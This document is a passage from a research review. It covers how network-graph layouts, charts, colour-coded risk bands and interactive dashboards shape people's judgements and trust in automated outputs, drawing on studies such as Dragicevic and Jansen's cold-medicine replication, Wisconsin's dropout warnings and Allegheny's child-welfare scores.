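This experiment does not show that ordinary software misleads people to the same extent. In the three-cluster drawing, which the researchers designed to break the usual rule, linked people were on average slightly further apart than unlinked people. A force-directed layout would rarely produce a drawing like this. The drawing with N in the wrong place is more realistic, since a node stuck in a local minimum would look much the same. With that drawing, the share of students who found two groups fell only from 45% to 38%. Even with the clearest drawing,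 fewer than half of the students found the two groups that the fieldwork suggested.

In a larger experiment, *The Effect of Spatial Arrangement on Judgments and Errors in Interpreting Graphs* (1997), the same researchers showed each of 80 graduate students three of five arrangements of one network. The students' views of who was prominent, who linked different parts of the network and who belonged together all changed with the arrangement. People in the centre of the drawing seemed more prominent than people at the edge. A suspect could therefore look like a ringleader because the program placed him in the centre.

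Layout does not affect every judgement, however. In a 2004 study by McGrath and Blythe, 133 business students looked at the formal and informal networks of an auditing team and judged how each member's power differed between the two. Some students saw the informal network with the most important people at the top, and others saw it with them in the centre. Neither layout made the students more accurate overall. Both layouts placed people according to their status, which may explain why the choice mattered less than in the earlier experiments.

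### How well people read marked groups

Many displays mark the groups with colours or outlines, so the reviewer does not have to find them. In *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams*, Saket, Simonetto and colleagues (2014) tested how well this works with 36 science and engineering students. A third saw coloured nodes without links, a third saw nodes with links, and a third saw nodes with links and each group enclosed in a coloured region. Everyone completed 81 tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two nodes or deciding whether two nodes belonged to the same group.

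Students who saw the regions got 94.8% of the group tasks right and were faster than the others, mainly because the borders made it easy to see which groups were next to each other. The regions did not make the links harder to follow. But a modularity algorithm produced the groups, and answers were counted as correct if they matched its output. The experiment therefore shows that people can read marked groups accurately, but it does not establish whether the groups meant anything.

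When the number of links quadrupled, accuracy on tasks that required following links fell from 86.4% to 75.5% without the regions and from 85.2% to 80.2% with them. Accuracy on the group tasks did not change significantly. As an investigation graph gets denser, its groups therefore remain easy to read while the links that are supposed to justify them become harder to check.

### When layouts show real groups

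Force-directed layouts can show real groups quickly and accurately if the groups are clear. Al-Naami and colleagues asked 139 people to count the "friendship groups" in artificial networks of 50, 100 or 300 nodes. The researchers had built three to seven groups into each network, so they knew the correct number. Each person saw 240 drawings. Some used one of three force-directed methods, and others placed the nodes along a line or around a circle, where groups appeared as dense bundles of links.

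LinLog, which is designed to separate groups, was the best of the force-directed methods. Its median accuracy was 100% when the groups had many links inside them and few between them. This is an advantage over a long list of links, in which few people could find five groups among 100 names.

When the groups were loose or poorly separated, LinLog's median accuracy fell to between 67% and 80%. Accuracy here means how close an answer was to the truth, so a person who counted two or four groups instead of three would score 67%. The drawings along a line or circle reached 100% when the nodes were in the order in which the researchers had generated them, but that order largely revealed the answer, and no investigator would have it. When software worked out the order from the links, accuracy was about 75% to 85%, only a modest improvement on LinLog.

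All three force-directed methods became less accurate as the networks grew, and the largest network had only 300 nodes. Investigators may work with far larger networks, whose groups are probably less tidy than the easy cases in the experiment. Every network contained at least three groups, so the experiment did not test how often people see groups in a network that has none, like the seating circle.

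## Whether charts and complex pictures make claims more believable

People can read a picture correctly without believing it. A reviewer can see that a graph has five coloured groups and still doubt that they are five gangs. Experiments with bar charts, line charts and dashboards help explain why a network graph might convince people, and when it might make them more sceptical.

### Two routes to belief

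A picture can persuade people by helping them understand the evidence. It can also persuade them by making a claim look scientific, so that they accept it without examining the evidence more closely. Psychologists call these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion.

Suppose an insurer's graph shows 11 suspicious claims that all lead to one garage. A reviewer might suspect the garage because the graph shows a pattern she would have missed in 11 separate files, or because the graph looks like the work of sophisticated software. She would refer the garage for investigation either way, so her decision alone does not show which reason persuaded her.

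A reviewer on the central route can still reach the wrong answer. If the software had merged two garages with similar names, even a clear graph would repeat the mistake. But she does respond to the evidence on the screen, so a garage with two weak links should worry her less than one with 11 strong ones. On the peripheral route, both graphs would convince her equally if they looked equally impressive.

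In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Dragicevic and Jansen found little evidence that ordinary, undistorted charts make claims more persuasive. Other scientific trappings can sway people, and the paper cites experiments in which nonsense mathematics raised people's opinion of research abstracts, irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more convincing, and needless jargon made unproven remedies easier to promote.

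### The cold medicine experiments

The main evidence that charts make claims more believable came from *Blinded with science*, a study that Tal and Wansink published in 2014. Participants read a short text reporting that 87% of people caught a cold without a new drug and 47% caught one with it. Some also saw a two-bar chart of the same figures. Of the 31 people who read only the text, 21 said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 28 of the 29 who also saw the chart. Since the chart added no information, Tal and Wansink concluded that its scientific look had persuaded people.

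Tal and Wansink ran a second experiment with a weaker drug, which reduced the share of people who fell ill from 83% to 63%. This time the text-only group also saw the two figures as numerals, to make the comparison fairer. The chart again increased belief in the drug, especially among people who believed strongly in science. About half an hour later, participants had to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness. The two groups did about equally well, which the researchers took as evidence that the chart had not improved understanding.

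Dragicevic and Jansen doubted this. The correct answer, 20, was the only round number in the text, so people could remember it without understanding what it meant. The experiment also had only 56 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the chart's effect on correct answers ran from 17 percentage points worse to 30 points better, so the chart could still have helped a lot.

### A test that separates the two routes

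To find out what people had understood, Dragicevic and Jansen asked a question that nobody could answer by repeating a number from the text. Participants had to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and estimate how many would still catch one if they took it. For the stronger drug, the answer is:

20 × 47/87 ≈ 11

For the weaker drug, it is 20 × 63/83, or about 15. The size of each participant's error was:

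error = |ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*))|

Here *p* is the participant's answer divided by 20 and *q* is the true proportion, such as 47/87. For the stronger drug, an answer of 11 gives an error of 0.04 and an answer of 5 gives 1.26. The formula gives the most weight to errors in answers near 0 or 20, because believing that a drug protects everyone is a worse mistake than being off by one person in the middle of the range.

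A chart that persuades people by making the evidence clearer should also reduce their errors, while one that persuades them only by looking scientific should increase belief and leave errors unchanged. To compare the effects on belief and errors on one scale, Dragicevic and Jansen divided each difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A chart that increased belief much more than understanding would probably be persuading people at least partly through its appearance.

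The four experiments included 623 people in total. The first used the stronger drug and the others used the weaker one. In the last column of the table, a ratio below 1 means people who saw the chart made smaller errors. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the chart on belief | Average error with the chart ÷ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, from 32 countries | No increase (87% said the drug worked, against 90% without the chart) | 0.65 (0.44–0.98) |
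| 2 | 164, on the same platform | No increase | 0.91 (0.63–1.35) |
| 3 | 176, on the same platform | No increase | 0.78 (0.55–1.08) |
| 4 | 160, all from the United States | Decrease | 0.97 (0.69–1.42) |

In the second experiment, many people seem to have entered the number who would stay well instead of the number who would fall ill. The third and fourth experiments used a slider that coloured in the sick people on the screen, which largely solved this problem.

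Across the four experiments, the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very likely reduced belief in the drug. Only the first experiment gives clear evidence of better understanding on its own. Its text-only group read the numbers spelled out in words, which probably made the chart more useful. Better understanding did not make people more confident in the drug, perhaps because some who misjudged it had overestimated it and others had underestimated it.

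The biggest difference from the original study was in the text-only groups. In Tal and Wansink's second experiment, people who saw no chart rated their belief in the drug at an average of 4.7 out of 9, while the equivalent group in the replication averaged 6.5. The original participants were unusually sceptical without a chart, which left more room for the chart to raise their ratings. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain the difference. Nationality seems an unlikely cause, because their fourth experiment recruited Americans on the platform Tal and Wansink used for their first.

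FORRT's entry on *Blinded with science*, in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed. The original finding rests on 117 people in two experiments, so the larger replication deserves more weight. The replication shows that researchers who want to attribute a picture's persuasiveness to its scientific look must also check whether the picture helped people understand. Pictures could still persuade by their looks in other settings, since two plain bars are not very impressive and participants had little reason to care about a fictional drug.

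### Charts compared with tables

Pandey and colleagues (2014) compared charts with tables, which is closer to the choice between a network graph and a list. According to Dragicevic and Jansen, charts were more persuasive to people who were neutral or already inclined to agree, and tables to people inclined to disagree. Similarly, in their own fourth experiment, the chart did relatively badly among people who doubted that anyone could make such a drug.

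If this pattern also holds for network graphs, a graph would most influence an investigator who already suspects the person at its centre, while a sceptical colleague might find a plain list more convincing. A graph could strengthen confirmation bias. However, Pandey and colleagues could not tell whether charts were more persuasive because they gave more information or because of how they looked.

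Charts are also quicker to read. In an experiment by Spence, summarised by Dragicevic and Jansen, people judged the difference between two quantities about equally well from a table and from a bar chart, but they were clearly faster with the chart. A reviewer with 200 alerts to clear may therefore have good reason to prefer charts, whatever effect they have on her beliefs.

### Why clutter may reduce trust

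Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a picture or a text. Earlier research has found that people tend to trust what they find easy to read. A cluttered picture should therefore seem less trustworthy than a simple one, contrary to the idea that complexity impresses people.

*Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of complexity with 543 people in the United States. Each person saw one interactive bar or line chart at one of three levels of complexity. The simplest charts compared two categories. The middle level used stacked bars or added a band of uncertainty around each line, and the most complex charts compared six categories. Half of the charts were about Covid vaccines. The others used the same numbers but were labelled as showing crop diseases in Croatia, so that the researchers could see how much the topic mattered.

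Participants rated their trust in the chart separately from their trust in the data behind it. As the charts became more complex, trust in the data fell for both bar and line charts. Trust in the chart fell only for line charts, which people liked more to begin with. The difference in chart trust came mainly from the clarity ratings, as the fluency explanation predicts.

People who saw complex charts were also less likely to agree that the chart clearly displayed its data source, although every chart displayed it the same way. Elhamdadi and colleagues suspect that the source was harder to spot among the other elements. Adding a source to a crowded investigation graph may therefore achieve little if nobody notices it.

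The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper gives no standardised measure and its printed statistics are inconsistent. For trust in the data, it gives a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if complexity had no effect. But the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, which researchers would not normally treat as significant. The result for trust in the chart is significant either way. According to the paper, people's general trust in science predicted their ratings more strongly than anything about the charts.

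The lower ratings may have another explanation. Participants had to answer questions about the chart before rating their trust, and the questions about complex charts required more complicated comparisons. Some people may have rated the chart lower because they had just struggled with harder questions. An investigator who only glances at a complex graph would not have this experience.

### The reasons people give

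Clarity is usually the main reason people give for trusting a picture. In *Trustworthy by Design*, McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025) asked people to rank groups of six charts and infographics by trustworthiness and explain their choices. Of the 37 people whose answers they analysed, 31 mentioned how easy a chart was to read. Simple charts generally ranked high and very technical ones low, probably because most participants lacked the knowledge to understand the technical ones.

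Participants disagreed about infographics, which mix data with text and illustrations. One called a dense infographic about a basketball dispute "meandering and cluttered", while another ranked it first because "it looked like there was tons of information backing up the graphic". The second reaction fits the idea that complexity impresses people, but it was not typical of the group.

McKinley and colleagues chose to study the reasons people can put into words, so their method would miss any influence that people do not notice. Someone who is unknowingly impressed by a complicated picture is unlikely to mention it in a survey, and may even say that she values simplicity.

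For *Data is Personal*, Peck, Ayuso and El-Etr (2019) interviewed 42 people in rural Pennsylvania and asked how useful they found ten graphics about drugs, not how far they trusted them. People often complained about confusing and cluttered graphics, and simple bar charts were among the favourites. But people who called a graphic clear usually meant that they could get the gist quickly, not that they understood the data in depth.

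Readers can grasp the gist of a network graph with a few tidy, coloured clusters almost at once. This processing fluency would make the graph more convincing, even if nobody could say which records supported the clusters. Saket and colleagues found that coloured groups remain easy to read in dense graphs, while individual links become harder to follow. Processing fluency therefore predicts that people will distrust a tangled hairball, but not every complex network.

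### Plain and decorated charts

Decoration also affects how credible people find a chart. In the first of two experiments in *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues showed 148 people plain bar charts and decorated versions of the same charts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average credibility rating was 5.04 for plain charts, 4.88 for charts with realistic images and 3.76 for charts in a cartoon style. The cartoon charts scored almost a full standard deviation below the plain ones, while the charts with realistic images scored only about an eighth of a standard deviation below.

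The second experiment tested the design elements separately. For each of four topics, 160 people ranked six versions of a chart by credibility. A hand-drawn font lowered a chart's rank by about 2.75 places, and cartoon bars lowered it by about one. Colour raised it by about one place compared with grey. This surprised the researchers, because participants in the first experiment had seemed to regard grey as more scientific. The mismatch is another reason not to rely entirely on people's own accounts of why they trust a picture.

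Song and colleagues think that people trust plain charts partly out of habit. Software has produced charts with the same standard fonts, muted colours and gridlines for decades, so this style now looks scientific and impartial. A plain chart therefore persuades through its style as well as its data. However, 22 of the 160 participants ranked plain charts as the least credible.

Investigation software usually draws people and links with plain shapes, standard fonts and a few strong colours. If the results for bar charts also apply to network graphs, this style should make a graph more credible, whether or not its links are correct. A printed list also looks plain and official, so style alone does not give the graph an obvious advantage over a list.

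### When extra detail increases reliance

The best evidence that detail can impress people comes from a dashboard experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). The researchers showed 83 people the output of a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. They had made the model predict that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

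Because most candidates pass, the model was still right 93.7% of the time, but a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. Participants did not know this or how the model worked. Each of them judged whether each of eight candidates would pass.

One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and brief information about where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results, and charts comparing the candidate with others on features such as grades. All the extra information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

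People with the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Over-reliance, the share of errors in which people followed the model, was 89.3% with the fullest dashboard and 75.3% in the other groups. People with the fullest dashboard also reported more trust in the model than those with the simplest one. Of the 28 people with the simplest dashboard, 12 noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups.

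The extra panels may have worked through their content as well as by looking impressive. The charts suggested that the model used many features, and the similar candidates' real results gave people evidence to reason from. A participant could have examined all of this carefully and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

But persuasion increased more than understanding. Only three participants, one in each group, partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody identified it fully. By Dragicevic and Jansen's proposed standard, this suggests that the look or amount of detail was at least part of what persuaded people. Correll and colleagues suggest that the extra information either reassured people or overwhelmed them.

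These results seem to conflict with those of Elhamdadi and colleagues, who found that complexity reduced trust. This may be because people in the earlier experiment had to read a crowded chart to answer questions, while people in the dashboard experiment could accept the model's answer without working through the other panels. Each extra panel was also fairly simple. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

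If this is right, the same network graph could affect two reviewers in opposite ways. A reviewer who has to trace a payment through a tangle of lines may become frustrated and distrust the whole graph, while one who only has to confirm a red node may take the tangle as a sign that the software has considered a lot of evidence.

### The missing comparison for network graphs

None of these experiments compared a network graph with a list or table of the same output, so none tests the central hypothesis directly. The dashboard experiment comes closest because it measured whether people followed a model's mistakes, but it varied the amount of information, not its form. The experiments on complexity and decoration measured trust or credibility, not reliance.

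A direct test would also need to measure understanding, as the cold medicine experiments show. Reviewers could estimate how many separate records support a link, or say whether a cluster would stay connected without one particular person. If reviewers with the graph answered better than those with the list, the graph would have helped them understand the evidence, even if some of it was false. If they accepted more wrong outputs but answered no better, the graph's appearance would be the more likely cause.

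## How colour bands turn uncertain scores into risk categories

In a risk display, a model usually gives each person a score, for example from 0 to 1, and the software divides the scale into green, amber and red bands. One early example was Purdue University's Course Signals, which *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes as a traffic light that showed students whether they were likely to succeed in a course. A colour is quicker to read than a score, but it contains less information.

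### From a score to a colour

Suppose an insurer's display turns amber at 0.40 and red at 0.70, and each score could be off by 0.05 in either direction. A claimant who scores 0.69 is amber and one who scores 0.71 is red, which makes the small difference between them look larger than it is. The first score could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.74 and the second anywhere from 0.66 to 0.76, so the scores don't establish which claimant is the greater risk. A third claimant, who scores 0.98, is also red, so the display hides the difference between him and the claimant at 0.71, which is much larger than the error.

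This matters most when the colour determines what happens next. If investigators open every red file and leave the amber ones for later, they investigate one claimant before another because of a 0.02 difference in score.

The choice of cut-offs may depend on workload as much as on risk. An insurer with enough staff for 50 investigations a month might set the red band so that about 50 claims a month fall into it. If the insurer hired more investigators and lowered the cut-off to 0.60, a claimant with a score of 0.65 would turn red without any new evidence against him. A reviewer who did not know how the cut-off was chosen might think that red meant fraud was likely.

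### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated how likely each middle school pupil was to finish high school on time. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools received a list with a colour next to each name: green for low risk of dropping out, yellow for moderate and red for high.

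The state education department set the cut-off at a 78.5% chance of graduating on time. It chose this figure to balance the number of pupils in each category, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Schools could set their own cut-off.

Unlike the insurer's display, the system took account of error. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives the rule:

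red: score + margin of error is below 78.5

green: score − margin of error is above 78.5

yellow: the range between them includes 78.5

Yellow therefore marked pupils whose scores were too uncertain to place confidently on either side of the cut-off, although a teacher could easily take it to mean medium risk. The rule also created two new boundaries. The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so a pupil with a score of 75 was red and one with 76 was yellow, even though the one-point difference was smaller than the margin.

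Pupils' colour ratings could also change for reasons unrelated to their schooling. When the state added a new exam to the calculations for 2016–17, the margins of error grew, with more pupils rated yellow and fewer rated red or green.

The colours did separate pupils by risk. Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 97% of green pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of yellow pupils and just under 70% of red ones. About 11% of pupils were red and 6% yellow each year. For 1,000 pupils, these rates give roughly the following numbers:

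| Colour | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Most pupils labelled red graduated on time, and more than a third of all pupils who did not graduate on time had been labelled green. The Markup describes the system as wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. But red only meant that a pupil's estimated chance of graduating on time was below 78.5%, so many red pupils would do so even if every estimate were perfect. Reading red as a prediction that a particular child will drop out would be a mistake.

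The same colour could also hide unequal treatment. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, the system gave White pupils a score of around 35 and non-White pupils a score closer to 60. Both scores were red, but a school that started with the lowest scores would help the White pupils first. The Markup found that the system wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Both findings can be true because the first compares pupils at equal risk and the second compares error rates across whole groups.

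To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of each boundary. These pupils were nearly identical apart from their label, so a jump in graduation rates at the boundary would probably be an effect of the label. Being labelled red rather than yellow raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and being labelled yellow rather than green raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

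The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that the system had no effect on pupils labelled high risk. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that, because they are consistent with either no benefit or a sizeable one.

The comparison did not test the effect of colour itself. A red label marked the pupils to help first, and the same label in black and white might have worked equally well. It is also hard to know what schools did with the labels because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received in response. One superintendent told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out'".

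The department withdrew the warnings in October 2023. It told district administrators in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. The letter did not mention the findings on race.

### Experiments on colours and labels

The most direct evidence on colour concerns risk matrices, grids that show how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. Each cell usually has a single colour. In a leaflet on its research, the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge reports that people's decisions were biased towards moving risks from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, and they are also the most likely to use such matrices. The centre recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

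On the insurer's display, this bias would favour reducing a risk from 0.72 to 0.68, which turns it from red to amber, over reducing another from 0.95 to 0.75, which leaves it red. The second reduction is five times as large. A manager who judges a fraud team by how many red nodes remain on the screen would encourage the same mistake.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people in which matrices were not always better than text for presenting risks.

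Readers can also take a colour as a verdict on the evidence beside it, as they might a written label. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, tested charts, text and labels with more than 1,500 participants, who repeatedly chose between two investment models. One model gave men and women the same return, while the other had a higher average return but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women.

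In the first experiment, people chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns in text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to work out the gap between men and women, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

The second experiment, with 410 people, did not replicate this result. People chose the fair model slightly more often with bar charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but they ran the test on thousands of resampled results, which can make even a trivial difference come out as significant. They also warn against comparing the two experiments directly, because the second used only a few of the original combinations of returns. Even so, the advantage of text seems to depend on which numbers people see.

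The second experiment also varied the colours of the bars, which made little difference. However, those colours showed which bar was for men and which was for women rather than marking anything as safe or dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of red and green.

In the third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some of which carried a warning that a model was unfair to one gender. Without a warning, they chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it was on the fair one. The false warning deterred people even though the chart below it showed that the model treated men and women equally.

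Choosing the biased model may have been reasonable, since it paid more on average and some people may have cared more about profit than fairness. But the false warning changed people's choices without changing the returns. An investigator might similarly avoid or pursue someone because of a red label, even when the file beside it contradicts it.

### How risk spreads along links

On a network graph, a person's colour may depend on other people. Suppose the insurer's software calculates everyone's displayed risk like this:

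displayed risk = ½ × own score + ½ × average score of contacts

A man has a score of 0.10, and his only contact has a score of 0.90. His displayed risk is half his own score plus half his contact's, or 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, so he is shown as amber instead of green. If the link between them is false, perhaps because the software confused two people with the same name, the amber rating is also wrong.

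The same link can make a suspicious person look safer. If the man is also the suspect's only contact, the formula gives the suspect 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which moves the suspect from red to amber. An investigator would then see two people at equal risk, although their individual scores are far apart.

The result also depends on how many contacts a person has and how the software combines the contacts' scores. The table shows the man's displayed risk under the original rule and under one that uses only his highest-scoring contact.

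| The man's contacts | Average of contacts | Highest contact |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.90 | 0.50 (amber) | 0.50 (amber) |
| One at 0.90 and three at 0.10 | 0.20 (green) | 0.50 (amber) |
| Three at 0.10 | 0.10 (green) | 0.10 (green) |

When a person's risk score is the average of their contacts' scores, a false link distorts it most if they have few contacts. If the system uses the highest contact score instead, one false link to a high-scoring person is enough to turn someone amber, however many harmless people they know.

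A high score can also affect more distant contacts if the software repeats the calculation. Suppose the man knows both the suspect and a woman who scores 0.10 and has no other contacts. The first calculation gives him 0.30. A second, based on the new scores, doubles her displayed risk to 0.20 because of the suspect, whom she may never have met.

A reviewer could easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a man is rated amber because he has a link to a suspect rated red. A reviewer who sees both the rating and the link may think they support each other. She would need to see his own score, calculated without the link, to know whether there is anything else against him.

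In Wisconsin, much of the information behind a pupil's colour was about their school and district, so a red mark next to a child's name looked more specific to that child than it was. Perdomo and colleagues found that adding individual details such as test scores to this information only slightly improved predictions. They argue that the state could have targeted help just as well without individual risk scores.

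Even a correct link can mislead. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. In one case, staff thought a child's score was too high because it included old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. The family relationship was real, but staff thought they could learn little from it about the child's current home.

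### When child-welfare staff override a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score in 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how staff used it. The software calculated two scores from 1 to 20 for every child in a report, one for the risk of removal from home and one for the risk of another report. Staff saw only the highest of these scores for any child in the report.

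This makes sense when danger to one child is enough to justify a visit. But an error about one child could raise the score for the whole family, and larger families had more chances of a high score.

The display also added a "mandatory screen-in" label if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test colour or compare ways of displaying the score.

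A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score or label. This created an unplanned test, because researchers could later calculate what the display should have shown.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those wrongly labelled. They overrode the other 43% of wrong labels, even though this meant asking a supervisor. The 57% may overstate how much staff relied on the label, because they investigated about 45% of all reports and would probably have investigated many of these families anyway. A wrong label meant only that correct data would not have triggered it, and the child could still have been at risk.

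Hotline staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, but only 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline staff had recognised real problems that the score did not reflect.

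Most of the errors were small, and in a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) call the scores "misestimated" instead of "erroneous". But staff investigated cases that deserved a mandatory label at about the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons. Staff could still hear the call and look up the family's records, which often contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well, nor might an investigator who sees the records only as a coloured graph.

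The transcripts from the Douglas County study cover 207 reports. The county's human services department randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 on a dial. Those teams discussed each report before looking at the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Staff knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful.

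The teams never questioned a score that agreed with them. When a score disagreed, they usually looked for faults in the software, such as giving too much weight to a family's past. This habit resembles the confirmation bias that Selten and colleagues found among police officers. It protected staff from wrong scores only when they had already reached the right decision.

Staff also created rough bands of their own. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but dismissed those in the middle, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". For each score, the screen showed the percentage of children the authorities were likely to remove from home within two years. It was below 5% for scores under 9 and only 35% for a score of 20, but staff discussed the scores and ignored the percentages.

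## What interactive dashboards and visual explanations do to checking

A reviewer can do little with a fixed picture except believe or doubt it, but an interactive display also lets her examine the data behind it. She can filter the graph by date or type of link, zoom in on one part, or drill down, which means clicking on an item to open its underlying records. These tools can make checking much easier, but they can also help her find support for what she already believes.

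### Testing a claim and searching for a pattern

Suppose the insurer's graph shows that 11 of 40 suspicious claims lead to the same garage. A reviewer can test whether this is unusual by changing the filter to show ordinary claims. If 270 of 1,000 ordinary claims also lead there, the garage's share is almost the same in both groups, and it may simply be the biggest garage in town. If only 20 do, its share is 2% of ordinary claims compared with 27.5% of suspicious ones, which supports her suspicion.

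Now suppose she has no particular test in mind and keeps changing the filters until something looks wrong. With four time periods, three minimum claim sizes and two types of link, she has 24 different views. If an innocent network has a 5% chance of showing a suspicious-looking cluster in any one view, and the views are independent, the chance of finding at least one such cluster is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

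Real views overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. After an hour of clicking, the reviewer may feel she has checked her suspicion thoroughly. A colleague who sees only her final screenshot doesn't know how many other views she tried.

Filters can also hide the evidence against a claim. Suppose ten people have 15 strong links among themselves and 30 weak links to outsiders. If the reviewer hides weak links to reduce clutter, the ten look like an isolated cell. Zooming in has the same effect if it pushes the outsiders off the screen.

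### The case for graphs

Companies that sell graph software argue that it makes automated results easier to check. Williams (2025), chief product officer of one such company, Cambridge Intelligence, makes this case in *How graph visualization builds trust in human-AI decision workflows*.

Williams starts with entity resolution, which often happens out of sight. He warns that a single wrong merge of two people with the same name can undermine confidence in a whole system. A graph can show analysts which records the software has joined, so they can correct its mistakes. They can also filter links by the software's confidence, open the details behind a link, and trace an alert through several shell companies to one owner. In computer security, a graph might reveal that dozens of alerts come from one infected device, which a list could easily hide.

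These are sensible uses, but Williams gives no test data, and some depend on details the software may have discarded. An analyst can check a merge only if the display keeps both original records. Filtering by confidence helps only if the confidence scores are reasonably accurate. Williams also says that graphs help investigators explain a flagged pattern to regulators or a court, but an explanation that is easy to follow can still rest on a wrong merge.

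His main aim is for analysts to trust the system, but a good display should also make them distrust it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting errors and counting how many of them people find.

### An experiment in which a graph helped

The best evidence in favour of graphs comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study in which undergraduates checked a language model's step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. The final analysis covered 125 students from two American universities, all of whom had taken at least one maths course beyond high school.

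Each student saw ten solutions in one of four randomly assigned formats. Nine solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step, and one was correct. The students had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if not, say which step was wrong.

One group read plain text. The other three had an interactive display with the problem on the left and the solution on the right, a short summary of the key numbers, matching colours for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps. The solution appeared as text, simple computer-style code or a graph. In the graph, nodes stood for quantities and links for the operations that connected them.

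| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong steps identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 60.1 seconds | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, on both measures. No two formats differed significantly in the time students took, so those with the graph found more errors without clearly working faster or slower.

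The first row needs some care, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which is better than any group's average. But students with the graph still accepted fewer wrong solutions than students with plain text, however either group judged the correct one. Students with the graph averaged 1.44 mistakes in ten answers, and at most one of these could have been about the single correct solution. They therefore accepted between 0.44 and 1.44 of the nine wrong solutions, or 5% to 16%. The same calculation for plain text gives 18% to 29%.

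The second row is stronger evidence that the students understood the solutions. Each solution had four to seven steps, so students who only guessed that something was wrong would usually have picked the wrong step.

Zhou and colleagues came close to testing the central hypothesis directly, and they found the opposite of what it predicts. They randomly assigned people to see the same reasoning as a graph or as text, and those who saw the graph relied less on wrong output. However, the graph did not do significantly better than the other two interactive formats, so much of the benefit may have come from the summary, colours or buttons, which the plain text lacked. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether the graph made people reject good answers.

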